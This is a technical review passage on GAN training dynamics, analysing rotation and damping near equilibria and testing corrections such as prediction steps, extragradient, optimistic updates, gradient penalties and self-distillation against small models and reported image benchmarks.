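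The outcome also depends on the step-size ratio. With one feature and τ = 0.3, the generator recovered the feature at τ̃ = 0.03, but the players settled into limit cycles at τ̃ = 0.2 and τ̃ = 0.4. At τ̃ = 0.47 they were stable again, but the discriminator still detected the feature.

The friction comes from the variance of single-sample gradients, so averaging several samples per step should weaken it. Averaging two samples would halve τη² in the successful run to 0.4, which is in the oscillating range. Larger minibatches would then make training less stable, the opposite of what happens in Chavdarova and colleagues' game. The effect of noise therefore depends on whether something in the model, such as a fixed weight length, turns random steps into damping.

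*Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (June 2026) extends the model to data with several classes, correlated features and non-zero averages, and gives the discriminator as many directions as there are features. The equations depend on this structure only through two matrices, one for the real data and one for the generator, which contain the average products of the feature coefficients. When the generator's step size is smaller than the discriminator's, learning starts once the largest eigenvalue of the real data's matrix exceeds τη². Correlated features can therefore be learned together even if each is too weak to be learned alone.

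Recovery also depends on the generator's matrix. If the generator assigns too little strength to a feature, perfect recovery of that feature becomes unstable. With τ = 0.5, τ̃ = 0.1 and η = 1, a feature of true strength 1.8 needs a generator strength above 1. The paper's main example has true strengths of 0.8 and 1.8 and generator strengths of 0.5 and 2.1. Recovery is stable when the generator assigns its smaller strength to the weaker true feature and its larger strength to the stronger one. Rotating the generator's matrix by more than about 34 degrees, while keeping both strengths the same, makes recovery unstable, and simulations with n = 12,000 agree closely with the equations. Greatly underestimating a feature's strength can also create equilibria at which the discriminator stays aligned with one of the generator's features.

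The paper also applied the linear model to MNIST with 64 features, measuring the distance between the learned directions and reference directions computed from held-out images. After 120,000 updates, a generator with strengths estimated separately for each digit reached a distance of 0.90, compared with 1.03 for one with the same total strength spread evenly. For some of the alternatives tested, the ranking was reversed before about 60,000 updates. In several runs the generator and discriminator were still strongly aligned at the end, so the difference may reflect how fast each version learns rather than where it would settle.

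## Corrections to the updates as tests of the diagnosis

If a GAN circles its equilibrium because nothing damps the rotation, adding damping should make it converge. Several proposed corrections to the updates add damping, so we can use each one to test this explanation. The results are easy to interpret in the small models, where we can calculate exactly what the correction changes. In a full network, the same correction may also shorten the steps or flatten the discriminator, and any of these changes could cause an improvement.

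### The prediction step

Yadav and colleagues proposed a correction called the prediction step. The generator moves as usual, from x to x′. The discriminator then responds to the point that the generator would reach by repeating the same move. On the pure coupling game L = bxy, one round is

x′ = x − αby

x̄ = x′ + (x′ − x) = 2x′ − x

y′ = y + βbx̄

Since x′ − x = −αby, the last line equals y + βbx′ − py, with p = αβb² as before. This is an ordinary alternating round with the extra term −py. The prediction removes a fraction p of the discriminator's parameter in every round, exactly as friction of strength c = αb² would. A larger generator step or a stronger coupling increases the friction.

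The matrix of one round has rows (1, −αb) and (βb, 1 − 2p), trace 2 − 2p and determinant 1 − p. For p below 1, the eigenvalues are a complex pair with modulus √(1 − p), so the radius shrinks by that factor each round. At p = 1, both eigenvalues are zero. For example, with α = β = b = 1, players who start at (1, 0) move to (1, 1) and then to (0, 0), whereas plain alternating updates from the same point return to it every six rounds. Above p = 1, the eigenvalues are real, and one of them reaches −1 at p = 4/3, beyond which the players diverge.

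The table compares this with the other update rules at p = 0.01, the value for the Dirac-GAN with step sizes of 0.2. The last two rules in the table appear later in this section.

| Update rule | Radius factor per round | At p = 0.01 | Rounds to come ten times closer | Converges for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | √(1 + p) | 1.0050 | never | no p |
| Alternating | 1 | 1 | never | no p (bounded for p < 4) |
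| Prediction | √(1 − p), for p < 1 | 0.9950 | 458 | p < 4/3 |
| Extragradient | √(1 − p + p²) | 0.9950 | 463 | p < 1 |
| Optimistic | √(½ + ½√(1 − 4p)), for p ≤ ¼ | 0.9949 | 454 | p < 1/3 |

In the first three rows, the discriminator responds to x′ + w(x′ − x), with w = −1 for simultaneous updates, w = 0 for alternating updates and w = 1 for the prediction step. The determinant of a round is 1 − wp, so any positive w damps the rotation.

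With several pairs of parameters, each pair has its own p, and the weakest coupling limits the speed. If the strongest coupling is ten times the weakest, a step size that gives p = 1 for the strongest pair gives p = 0.01 for the weakest, so the weakest pair takes the 458 rounds shown in the table.

Yadav and colleagues also derived a damped oscillator, but the decay rate they print does not follow from their equation. For one pair of parameters the equation is

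d²x/dt² = −Σx − αΣ · dx/dt, with Σ = βb²/α.

Substituting e^(λt) gives λ = −αΣ/2 ± √(α²Σ²/4 − Σ), so the oscillation decays at the rate αΣ/2. The printed rate, α√Σ/2, is correct only when Σ = 1. With equal step sizes, the printed rate is twice the true rate for the Dirac-GAN and a tenth of the true rate for the game 10xy. One round takes α units of time in this equation, so the corrected rate gives a decay of p/2 per round, which agrees with √(1 − p) for small p.

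### An older method and a theorem that misses the rotation

The same extrapolation was used in convex optimisation before GANs existed, as part of the Chambolle–Pock method (also called the primal-dual hybrid gradient method). That method handles losses with a bilinear coupling plus a convex term for each player. When the convex terms are zero, its updates are the same as the prediction step.

Chambolle and Pock's original proof required p < 1. *On the improved conditions for some primal-dual algorithms* (2022) raised the limit to 4/3 and proved that no larger one is possible. *The Chambolle–Pock method converges weakly with θ > 1/2 and τσ‖L‖² < 4/(1+2θ)* (2023) extended the result to partial extrapolation. In the notation used here, its condition is p < 4/(1 + 2w) for w above ½, the same limit that the eigenvalues of the pure coupling game give. At the limit, the difference between x in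 one round and x two rounds later tends to zero, because the eigenvalue −1 makes the players alternate between two positions.

When w is at most ½, the eigenvalues of the coupling game give the same formula, but the known convergence guarantee for general convex terms requires a smaller p. At w = ¼, the coupling game allows p up to about 2.67, while *The Chambolle-Pock method converges weakly with 0 < θ ≤ 1/2* (2026) proves convergence for p up to 1.75.

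Yadav and colleagues proved a separate theorem for noisy gradients. It has these premises:

- The loss is convex in the generator's parameters and concave in the discriminator's, and the discriminator's gradient changes at a bounded rate as the generator moves.
- The noisy gradients have bounded mean squares, and the players' expected squared distances from the saddle point stay bounded.
- Both step sizes shrink as 1/√k, where k is the round number.

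Under these premises, the average (x̂, ŷ) of the iterates approaches a saddle point (x*, y*) in the sense that the expected gap L(x̂, y*) − L(x*, ŷ) falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

Gidel and colleagues, in their paper on variational inequalities, found a serious weakness in this measure. On the game xy, the saddle point is at the origin, so both terms of the gap are zero wherever the players are. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for the game that motivated the prediction step. When they adapted the proof to a better measure, they got a larger noise term than plain averaged gradient steps have, by a factor of one plus the largest rate at which the gradients change. The theorem thus provides no evidence that prediction improves on averaging alone.

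The required schedule also removes most of the damping. If both step sizes are 0.2/√k in the Dirac-GAN, then p is 0.01/k near the equilibrium, and the players' distance from it shrinks as k^(−0.005). After a million rounds, the distance has fallen by about 7%. The argument that prediction cures rotation therefore depends on the eigenvalues at constant step sizes, and practitioners have mostly used prediction with constant step sizes too.

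### The 2017 experiments

Yadav and colleagues first tested prediction on a small adversarial network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd while ignoring noise added to the images. With a step size of 0.0001, prediction made hardly any difference. At 0.001, the network collapsed early without prediction and trained stably with it. The quadratic model fits the first result, since dividing the step size by ten divides p by a hundred. But the model does not explain the collapse at 0.001, because in the model alternation alone keeps the players on a bounded orbit until p reaches 4.

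They then trained the convolutional DCGAN on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, using Adam, five step sizes and five random seeds. They also tested the unrolled GAN, an earlier remedy by Luke Metz and colleagues. Before each generator update, this method simulates several more discriminator steps (five in these runs). It computes the generator's gradient against the resulting discriminator, then discards the simulated steps.

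| Method | Collapsed runs out of 25 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 20 | 35 |
| Unrolled GAN | 14 | 139 |
| DCGAN with prediction | 1 | 38 |

At the default step size of 0.0002, prediction prevented every collapse. At 0.001, DCGAN and the unrolled GAN collapsed on all five seeds, while the predictive version still produced reasonable images. This was a large improvement for 2017 and required almost no extra computation.

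The results fit the rotation account less well than they first appear to. On L = bxy, simulating K discriminator steps adds a curvature of Kβb² to the generator's side, or twice that if the gradient passes through the simulated steps. With K = 5 and p = 0.01, the radius shrinks by at least 2.5% per round, about five times as fast as with prediction. If damping alone determined stability, the unrolled GAN should have been more stable than the GAN with prediction at small step sizes. Large step sizes could reverse the order, because the model's unrolled updates become unstable at p = 4/11 when the gradient does not pass through the simulated steps. However, the unrolled GAN also collapsed at least three times at the default step size.

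Momentum is another difficulty for the diagnosis, because more positive momentum should make divergence faster in a rotating game. When Yadav and colleagues raised Adam's momentum from 0.5 to 0.9 at the default step size, all three methods were stable, although DCGAN's images were worse than those from the other two.

The table shows where prediction helped most with Stacked GAN, a larger network that was then state of the art. It gives Inception Scores on CIFAR-10 (higher is better), where real images scored 11.51.

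| Step size | Epochs | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 200 | 8.44 | 8.55 |
| 0.0005 | 40 | 5.80 | 8.10 |
| 0.0005 | 200 | 7.90 | 8.13 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 1.42 | 7.79 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 1.52 | 7.96 |

Prediction kept training from failing at the largest step size and sped it up at the middle one. Both versions scored best at the smallest step size, where the gain of 0.11 from prediction was no larger than the reported uncertainty, so prediction added little to final quality for anyone willing to train slowly.

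### Extragradient and optimistic updates

Extragradient, which Galina Korpelevich introduced in 1976, takes a trial step for both players, then updates them from the starting point using the direction computed at the trial point. In the pure coupling game, a small trial step moves the players further round the circle, where the update direction points more inward relative to the starting point. Using that direction more than offsets the outward drift of an ordinary gradient step, so the players move inward.

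The price is a second gradient computation per player. Optimistic updates avoid it by reusing the previous gradient. If g_t is the generator's gradient in round t, the generator's update is

x_(t+1) = x_t − 2h·g_t + h·g_(t−1),

and the discriminator does the same with the signs reversed. The difference g_t − g_(t−1) serves as a forecast of the next change in the gradient. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proved that the last iterates converge on bilinear games. That proof needed ever smaller steps for higher accuracy. Liang and Stokes (2018), in *Interaction Matters*, showed that a fixed step suffices and that convergence is exponential.

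Liang and Stokes found that in optimistic, implicit and predictive updates, the coupling itself produces the inward pull, which is proportional to b². The same coupling slows down simultaneous updates in games with curvature. Because the pull depends on b², these corrections have little effect on pairs of parameters that are weakly coupled.

*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues, 2018) went beyond convex-concave losses. It proved that methods with an extragradient step converge in every "coherent" problem, meaning one whose solutions are the same as those of an associated variational inequality, a condition on the gradients across the whole space. Ordinary mirror descent can fail to converge in such problems, even in a bilinear one with a single solution. It is hard to check whether a given GAN satisfies the coherence condition.

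Gidel and colleagues combined these methods with Adam and trained Wasserstein GANs on CIFAR-10 for 500,000 generator updates. They tuned each method and ran it with five seeds. "Extrapolation from the past" is their variant of the optimistic update. The table gives the mean of the best Inception Scores.

| Update rule, with Adam | DCGAN, clipped weights | ResNet, gradient penalty | ResNet, averaged weights |
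|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 6.05 | 7.51 | 7.68 |
| Alternating, five discriminator steps | 5.45 | 7.57 | 8.01 |
| Extragradient | 6.38 | 7.90 | 8.47 |
| Extrapolation from the past | 5.98 | 7.84 | 8.01 |
| Optimistic | 5.74 | 7.98 | 8.18 |

Extragradient improved on the baselines in every column. On the smaller network, though, simultaneous updates beat both optimistic variants and the alternating rule, the reverse of their order on L = bxy. Averaging the weights improved results on the ResNet by up to about half a point, for methods with and without damping. If the damped versions had fully settled, averaging should have had little rotation left to cancel. Averaging may instead have smoothed out minibatch noise, which the previous section showed to be a problem for extragradient too.

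On the pure coupling game, Liang and Stokes's modified prediction step is identical to consensus optimisation, a method that penalises both players' gradients. They compared the methods on two small problems, each with 16 random seeds and simultaneous updates. Consensus optimisation performed differently from the other methods when the GAN had to learn the covariance of a Gaussian, but the difference disappeared on a ring of eight Gaussians. The ranking of the methods therefore depended on the loss surface, even in two dimensions.

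### A penalty on the discriminator's slope

Another remedy changes the discriminator's objective. Mescheder and colleagues subtract from it a penalty on the squared slope of the logit with respect to the input image. The R1 version averages this over real samples,

R1 = (μ/2) E‖∇s(real sample)‖²,

and the R2 version averages it over generated ones. Both simplify an earlier penalty by Kevin Roth and colleagues, who had derived theirs as an approximation to instance noise.

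In the Dirac-GAN the slope of the logit is ψ everywhere, so both penalties equal (μ/2)ψ², the friction term that Fiez and Ratliff used when they varied the step-size ratio. With equal speeds and a general loss, the eigenvalues of the flow are

λ = −μ/2 ± √(μ²/4 − f′(0)²).

Both eigenvalues have a negative real part for any positive μ. The rotation stops at μ = 2|f′(0)|, which is 1 for the logarithmic loss, and both eigenvalues are then −½. At μ = 0.1 they are −0.05 ± 0.50i, so the radius shrinks by about 47% per turn. At μ = 10 they are about −0.025 and −9.975, so the players return to equilibrium without rotating, but only half as fast as at μ = 0.1.

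The zero-centred penalty provides a cleaner test than instance noise because its damping does not depend on the curvature of the loss. With this penalty, the Dirac-GAN converges even when the loss is linear, and the critical penalty strength is 2.

A penalty's effect depends on the slope it is centred on. WGAN-GP, a common version of the Wasserstein GAN, penalises slopes that differ from 1. Near the equilibrium ψ = 0, this pushes ψ away from zero, and Mescheder and colleagues found that WGAN-GP does not converge on the Dirac-GAN. Two penalties of similar form therefore have opposite effects in the small model, as the damping explanation predicts. But they also noted that WGAN-GP had worked well in practice, and did not explain why.

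Under certain assumptions, simultaneous and alternating updates with R1 or R2 regularization provably converge exponentially to an equilibrium for general GANs, provided the steps are small enough and the generator and discriminator start close enough to that equilibrium.

1. Some generator reproduces the data exactly, and the equilibrium discriminator's logit is 0 on the data and in a small region around them.
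2. The loss satisfies f′(0) ≠ 0 and f″(0) < 0. (A separate proof covers the linear loss.)
3. The equivalent equilibria form smooth surfaces in parameter space. Leaving the discriminator's surface must change either its logits or their slopes on the data, to second order. Leaving the generator's surface must cause a first-order change that the discriminator can detect.

The theorem drops Nagarajan and Kolter's requirement that nearby generators cover the same region as the data, so it applies to images that lie on a low-dimensional surface. Its first premise, that the generator reproduces the data exactly, still rarely holds in practice.

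Mescheder and colleagues tested the penalties on four two-dimensional data sets with six network designs. R1 and R2 did slightly better than unpenalised training and WGAN-GP. Unpenalised training converged on these problems instead of circling forever. It reached a different kind of equilibrium, which they call an energy solution, where the discriminator is not flat around the data. The Dirac-GAN has no such equilibrium, so unpenalised networks need not fail as badly as it suggests.

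The penalty made a larger difference on images. GANs trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on celebrity faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels soon collapsed to a few kinds of sample without R1, but trained stably with it. Besides causing rotation, however, a steep discriminator saturates the generator's gradient under one loss and makes it very large under the other, and R1 limits both effects. The image runs therefore show that restraining the slope works, but not which of these problems it solved.

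### Anchoring the generator to its own average

Many image GANs keep a running average of the generator's weights for use after training. Nowinowski and Krawiec also use this average during training. Their self-distillation method feeds the same random input to the current and averaged generators and penalises the difference between the two images.

In the Dirac-GAN, let φ be the averaged parameter, ε the rate at which it follows θ, and k the strength of the penalty (k/2)(θ − φ)². With equal speeds, the eigenvalues of the flow solve

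λ³ + (k + ε)λ² + b²λ + εb² = 0.

The Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a test on a polynomial's coefficients, implies that all three roots have negative real parts exactly when the coefficients are positive and (k + ε)b² exceeds εb². Any positive k and ε satisfy these conditions. An ordinary average that does not influence training traces a narrower orbit, but the generator itself keeps circling.

The equation's roots also give the rates of convergence. With |b| = ½, k = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the rotation decays at a rate of about 0.05, the same as under a slope penalty of 0.1. The third root, about −0.01, describes a slower phase in which the generator is already close to the data, but the average still lags behind and pulls on it. The discriminator's slope offsets that pull until the average catches up.

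The table gives the FID (lower is better) of several image GANs. FFHQ contains photographs of faces, and LSUN Church contains photographs of churches.

| Network and data | Baseline | With self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2-ADA, FFHQ | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| ProjectedGAN, FFHQ | 3.90 | 3.15 |
| StyleNAT, FFHQ | 2.17 | 2.27 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA, LSUN Church | 4.60 | 4.16 |
| ProjectedGAN, LSUN Church | 2.11 | 1.91 |
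| StyleGAN-XL, ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 2.24 | 2.02 |

The method improved five of the six baselines. With it, ProjectedGAN matched its baseline's FID on FFHQ after about a third as many training images, although each image took 51% more computing time. Four of the six baselines were weaker than the published models, whose FIDs were 3.39 for ProjectedGAN on faces, 1.59 for ProjectedGAN on churches, 2.05 for StyleNAT and 1.51 for StyleGAN-XL. The self-distilled versions beat only the 3.39 for ProjectedGAN on faces.

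They also measured how much the image for a fixed random input changed between training checkpoints. For StyleGAN2-ADA on FFHQ, the average change fell from 0.375 to 0.295 on a perceptual scale with the penalty. This is consistent with the penalty suppressing cycling, but a penalty on change would reduce this number even without cycling.

In a more revealing experiment, they penalised the distance between the generator's current weights and an older copy of them, instead of comparing images. In the Dirac-GAN, the generator's single weight is also its output, so anchoring the weight also anchors the sample, and using an old copy generally damps the rotation much as using an average does. In ProjectedGAN on FFHQ, the weight penalty made the training curve smoother, but its best FID was 3.85, barely better than the baseline's 3.90 and far from 3.15. Less fluctuation therefore did not by itself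 produce better images, and most of the gain seems to come from something the Dirac-GAN lacks, perhaps the extra guidance that an image comparison gives a deep network.

### Velocities that decay and players that do not arrive

Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, treat training as a physical system with a controller that applies friction. They differentiate the gradient flow once more with respect to time, which gives an equation for the players' accelerations in terms of their velocities. For L = bxy it is

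d²x/dt² = −b · dy/dt

d²y/dt² = b · dx/dt

The controller adds a friction term, −δ times each player's own velocity, and a cross-coupling term of strength χ that contains the other player's velocity. Luo and colleagues prove that if C bounds the second derivatives of the loss and δ exceeds 2C, the velocities shrink exponentially, whatever the value of χ. From this they conclude that the equilibrium is exponentially stable.

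The velocity result is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The players' positions do not appear on the right-hand side of the linearised equations, so the corresponding columns of the Jacobian contain only zeros. The Jacobian therefore has a zero eigenvalue for every parameter, and nothing pulls the positions toward the saddle point. In the original flow, a player's velocity is its gradient, so a player at rest must have a zero gradient. With the controller, the velocity no longer equals the gradient, so the players can come to rest anywhere.

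The pure coupling game shows how far short they fall. Take χ = 0 and let the players start with the velocities that the gradient flow would give them. Adding up all their movement, they stop at a distance from the saddle point of

δ/√(δ² + b²)

times the distance at which they started. Here C is at least |b|, so the theorem requires δ above 2|b|, and the players stop at least 89% as far away as they began. Stronger friction leaves them even closer to where they started. The proof establishes that motion dies out, which would also be true of a training run that someone switched off.

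The algorithm that Luo and colleagues actually ran is different. It adds the control term to the parameter step instead of the acceleration. With equal step sizes h, a round on L = bxy becomes

x′ = x − h(1 − δ)by + hχbx

y′ = y + h(1 − δ)bx + hχby

The friction parameter δ now only shortens the steps. The cross term changes the radius, pulling both players inward if χb is negative and pushing them outward if it is positive. The Dirac-GAN has b = −½ in the convention used here, so a positive χ damps it if the steps are small enough, and Luo and colleagues show the players spiralling into the equilibrium. In a larger network, their rule pairs each generator parameter with the discriminator parameter at the same position in the list, so whether a given direction is damped or amplified depends on the order in which the software stores the weights. The theorem's condition does not help either,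 because for the Dirac-GAN it requires δ above 1, which would reverse the sign of 1 − δ and move both players the wrong way along their own gradients.

Luo and colleagues nevertheless report good results. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA for seven days on each data set and tried nine combinations of δ and χ.

| Data | Baseline FID | Best of nine settings | Baseline range, last day | Range for best setting, last day |
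|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.37 | 2.91 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LSUN Cat, 256 × 256 | 10.48 | 8.18 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| FFHQ, 1024 × 1024 | 7.81 | 5.46 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

Of the 27 controlled runs, 25 beat their baseline. The weakest setting, with δ = 0.001 and χ = 0.0001, shortens each step by 0.1% and adds one ten-thousandth of the opponent's gradient, yet it lowered the FID on FFHQ from 7.81 to 6.06. This raises doubts about the explanation, because such a small change can hardly have supplied the missing damping unless the opponent's gradients are enormous by comparison. At this δ, a hundred times more cross-coupling gave a worse FID on all three data sets. Variation between runs may account for part of the improvement, but the reported ranges cover only the last day of training and do not measure that variation. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the stability of the discrete updates remains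 to be proved.

### Telling a cure for rotation from a cure for overpowering

In the pure coupling game, the only defect is missing damping, and any positive amount of damping fixes it. Neither is guaranteed in a full network. If a remedy works there, it proves that the change can prevent the failure, but not that missing damping was the cause, because the same change may also fix failures with other causes.

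Prediction is a good example, because Yadav and colleagues had another cause in mind, a generator that overpowers the discriminator and slides off the saddle. In the local quadratic model with curvatures a and c, the determinant of one round is

(1 − αa)(1 − βc) − wp,

where w is again the amount of extrapolation. Take the earlier example of a generator that gains by leaving the equilibrium, with a = −1, b = 2, c = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Simultaneous updates hold it there only if the discriminator's step size is more than 6.67 times the generator's. Alternating updates need a ratio above 1.82, and the prediction step needs only 1.05. Prediction can therefore stop a slide-off as well as a rotation, and a count of collapsed runs with and without it does not separate the two.

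Varying w could help test whether undamped rotation is the only fault. If it is, any w above zero brings convergence. In the slide-off example with a step-size ratio of 1.5, convergence begins only when w exceeds about 0.3. Yadav and colleagues compared w = 0 with w = 1. Running the same network at values in between, with the step sizes and momentum fixed and several seeds for each value, would show whether stability improves as soon as w rises above zero or only beyond a threshold. A threshold would suggest that rotation is not the only cause, though momentum or simultaneous updates could also create one, because they add an outward drift that the damping must first cancel.

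## Whether full-size GANs fail for these reasons

Judging from the small models, full-size GANs may fail because their parameters rotate near the equilibrium with little damping, so the generator and discriminator keep oscillating instead of converging. The rotation and damping depend on eigenvalues, which researchers have measured in trained networks. It is harder to test whether they cause the failures, because a run can also fail far from any equilibrium, where the eigenvalues at the equilibrium no longer describe the motion.

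### Measuring rotation

*The Numerics of GANs*, by Mescheder and colleagues, reports an early measurement on eight Gaussian clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, arranged on a circle of radius 1. Both networks had four hidden layers of 16 units. With simultaneous updates, the generator jumped from cluster to cluster and had not converged after 20,000 steps. Consensus optimisation, a damped method, did converge, and at the point it reached, most eigenvalues of the ordinary game lay very close to the imaginary axis. The Dirac-GAN with thick data predicts something similar. For a variance of 0.0001, its eigenvalues have a real part 20,000 times smaller than the imaginary part, and simultaneous updates converge only for step sizes below 0.0002.

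Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, extended the measurements to images. They trained GANs with the non-saturating loss and with WGAN-GP, the gradient-penalised Wasserstein GAN, on a one-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The full Jacobian of such networks is enormous, so they computed only its largest eigenvalues and added a test that needs less computation, the path-angle. They drew a straight line from the initial parameters to the best ones found in training, and a little beyond. The path-angle at each point on the line is the cosine of the angle between the line and the two players' combined gradient. This cosine abruptly changes sign at the best parameters if they only attract the players, whereas if the players only circle them, it stays near zero along most of the line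 and has a bump close to the best parameters.

Every combination of loss and data set produced the bump. The image GANs also showed a sign change, so their players were both circling and approaching the end point. Many eigenvalues had large imaginary parts. The eigenvalues clustered near the imaginary axis under the non-saturating loss and extended further to the stable side under WGAN-GP. One could not predict this ranking from the Dirac-GAN, where WGAN-GP fails to converge.

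The training dynamics of real GANs therefore do rotate, and at least some have little damping. But Berard and colleagues measured successful runs, at the best parameters each one reached. They mainly report networks trained with extragradient or its combination with Adam, because plain gradient descent was unstable on the Gaussian mixture and Adam sometimes ended at unstable points. The largest eigenvalues are also a poor guide to slowly rotating directions, where damping may be weakest.

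### Moving the eigenvalues

If weak damping causes the oscillation, then moving the eigenvalues away from the imaginary axis should stop it. Consensus optimisation was designed to do this. It adds (γ/2)‖v‖² to the loss each player minimises, where v is the vector of both players' updates under the original gradient flow. This term is zero only where both players' gradients vanish. If J is the Jacobian of the original flow at an equilibrium, the new Jacobian is J − γJᵀJ. In the pure coupling game L = bxy, the eigenvalues change from ±ib to −γb² ± ib, and the negative real part damps the oscillation.

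Mescheder and colleagues also state an upper bound on the ratio of imaginary to real parts, but the bound is too low. For L = xy it gives 1/(2γ), while the true ratio is 1/γ. Their argument still holds because the true ratio also falls as γ rises.

With γ = 10, consensus optimisation converged smoothly on the eight clusters. On CIFAR-10, with a DCGAN of three convolutional layers, it kept both players' losses almost constant, whereas they fluctuated strongly under alternating updates. The Inception Scores (higher is better) rose at similar rates and ended only slightly higher with consensus optimisation, so the fluctuations did little harm to image quality. The comparison is imperfect because only the alternating run used batch normalisation. Mescheder and colleagues add that their local theory cannot explain why the losses were nearly constant throughout training.

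A constant loss can also be a bad sign, because the penalty draws the players toward any point where both gradients vanish. Suppose the generator is at a maximum of its own loss, L = −(k/2)x². Ordinary training moves it away at rate k. The penalty changes this rate to k − γk², which is negative when k exceeds 1/γ. With γ = 10, the generator gets stuck at any maximum with a curvature above 0.1. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the method can stabilise poor solutions and works less well in deeper networks. They warned a year later, in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, that it can create spurious points of attraction, which are usually harmless in simple examples but may be a problem in deep networks.

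### Rotation or inaccurate steps

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chongli Qin and colleagues instead blame the error that finite steps introduce. They accept that GANs rotate during training, but note that near a Nash equilibrium, the exact gradient flow converges if there is any damping, at a rate that does not depend on the speed of rotation. They therefore follow the flow more accurately with Runge–Kutta methods, which combine several gradient evaluations per step.

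Their small example is equivalent to L = xy − 0.05y². With a step size of 0.2, simultaneous updates diverge, while a second-order Runge–Kutta method brings the players about 1% closer to equilibrium per step. Alternating updates already remove the harmful part of the error in this game. They converge at the same rate as Runge–Kutta (the determinant is 1 − βc = 0.98) without the extra gradient evaluations.

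Qin and colleagues found that in larger networks the generator's gradient could explode even with accurate steps, especially when the generator's samples were poor and the discriminator separated them perfectly from the data. So they penalised the discriminator for the squared size of the generator's gradient. They trained competitive GANs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with this penalty and a Runge–Kutta method, without Adam. The discriminator's loss stayed near log 4 and the generator's near log 2, the values they would have if the discriminator output ½ everywhere. With the penalty, even simultaneous steps succeeded on a two-dimensional problem.

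In the pure coupling game, the generator's gradient is by, so a penalty of strength λ subtracts λb²y² from the discriminator's objective and gives the discriminator friction 2λb². The method's success therefore doesn't show whether the instability comes from inaccurate steps or missing damping. Qin and colleagues also argue that pure rotation cannot occur in neural GANs, because the discriminator's loss on real samples does not depend on the generator and has its own curvature. However, this curvature can be zero in some directions when the data is thin, as in the Dirac-GAN.

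Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, tested the effect of finite steps more directly. They derived the drift that the steps add to the flow, identified the parts that can destabilise the game, and added terms to the losses to cancel them, which improved GAN training. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) describes the improvement for simultaneous updates as drastic and uses the drift to explain why they perform differently from alternating ones. The outward push calculated earlier for the pure coupling game therefore seems to matter in real networks too, at least when both players update simultaneously.

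### Stable points that are not Nash equilibria

Berard and colleagues also computed the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian of each player's own loss, to test whether either player could lower its loss while the other stayed fixed. The generator was always at a saddle point, where it could have improved in at least one direction. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was at a saddle point too. These GANs produced good samples, and most had reached stable points, but those points were not local Nash equilibria.

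The local quadratic model allows this when a is negative and the discriminator responds quickly enough. Berard and colleagues illustrate it with a game that is not zero-sum, in which two generator parameters x₁ and x₂ lower

(x₂ − yx₁ − 1)² − ½(x₁ + yx₂ − 1)²

while the discriminator's parameter y lowers y(5x₁ + 4x₂ − 9). At (1, 1, 0) the generator could improve by changing x₁. As soon as it does, the discriminator changes y and rotates the surface, so that the downhill direction turns uphill. The eigenvalues of the flow are about −0.18 and −0.41 ± 3.27i, so the players spiral in. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball that stays at the centre of a saddle because the saddle spins fast enough.

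These findings make the step-size ratio τ more relevant than the theory for perfect generators suggests. At the points Berard and colleagues measured, the generator's curvature is negative in some directions, so the generator could move away along those directions if the discriminator learns slowly. The discriminator's largest curvatures were also much higher under the non-saturating loss than under WGAN-GP, and high curvature limits the discriminator's step size. A single network can therefore have both very stiff directions and weakly damped rotation. Nie and Patel found this combination hard to correct in their small model.

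### The case against seeking a saddle point

Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019), in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, question whether a GAN should converge to a saddle point. At a saddle point, the discriminator is the best response to the generator, and they consider such a discriminator a poor guide for the generator. An unrestricted discriminator can memorise the finite training set and separate it perfectly from any generator's samples, so its loss does not distinguish a good generator from a bad one. Limiting the discriminator's slope avoids this but requires a measure of image similarity, and the usual measure, the distance between pixel values, matches human perception poorly. Since GANs still produce realistic images, Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the interaction between two partly trained networks must be the reason.

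They call this effect implicit competitive regularisation. Training both players together can stabilise points that would be unstable if only one of them were learning. Their example is L = x² + 10xy + y², which has a = 2, b = 10 and c = −2 in the local quadratic model. At the origin, the discriminator is at a minimum of the loss it is trying to raise, so it would leave if the generator stood still. For simultaneous updates, the outcome depends on who takes the larger steps:

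| Generator's step α | Discriminator's step β | Change in distance per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01 | −3.7% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | +4.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | +11.6% |

Fiez and Ratliff studied a point of the same kind and counted escaping it as an advantage of a fast discriminator. But Schäfer and colleagues believe that good generators are found at such points. They assume that a discriminator learns to detect visually obvious flaws sooner than subtle ones. Joint training would then favour generators whose remaining flaws are slow for the discriminator to learn and hard for people to see.

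To test the assumption, researchers stopped training on CIFAR-10 at different stages and trained a new discriminator against each frozen generator. Every discriminator became almost perfect, but more slowly when the generator had a higher Inception Score. They also trained a GAN on MNIST until its images were good. The losses stayed fairly steady when both networks then kept learning. When the generator was frozen instead, the discriminator's loss fell quickly to near zero and its weights moved away from their earlier values faster. Once the generator could learn again, it easily exploited the overtrained discriminator.

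The MNIST result is weaker evidence than it looks, because any network learns a fixed target more easily than a moving one, whether or not it started at a stable point. Schäfer and colleagues also concede that the stability is often weak and temporary, and that joint training on MNIST would eventually diverge.

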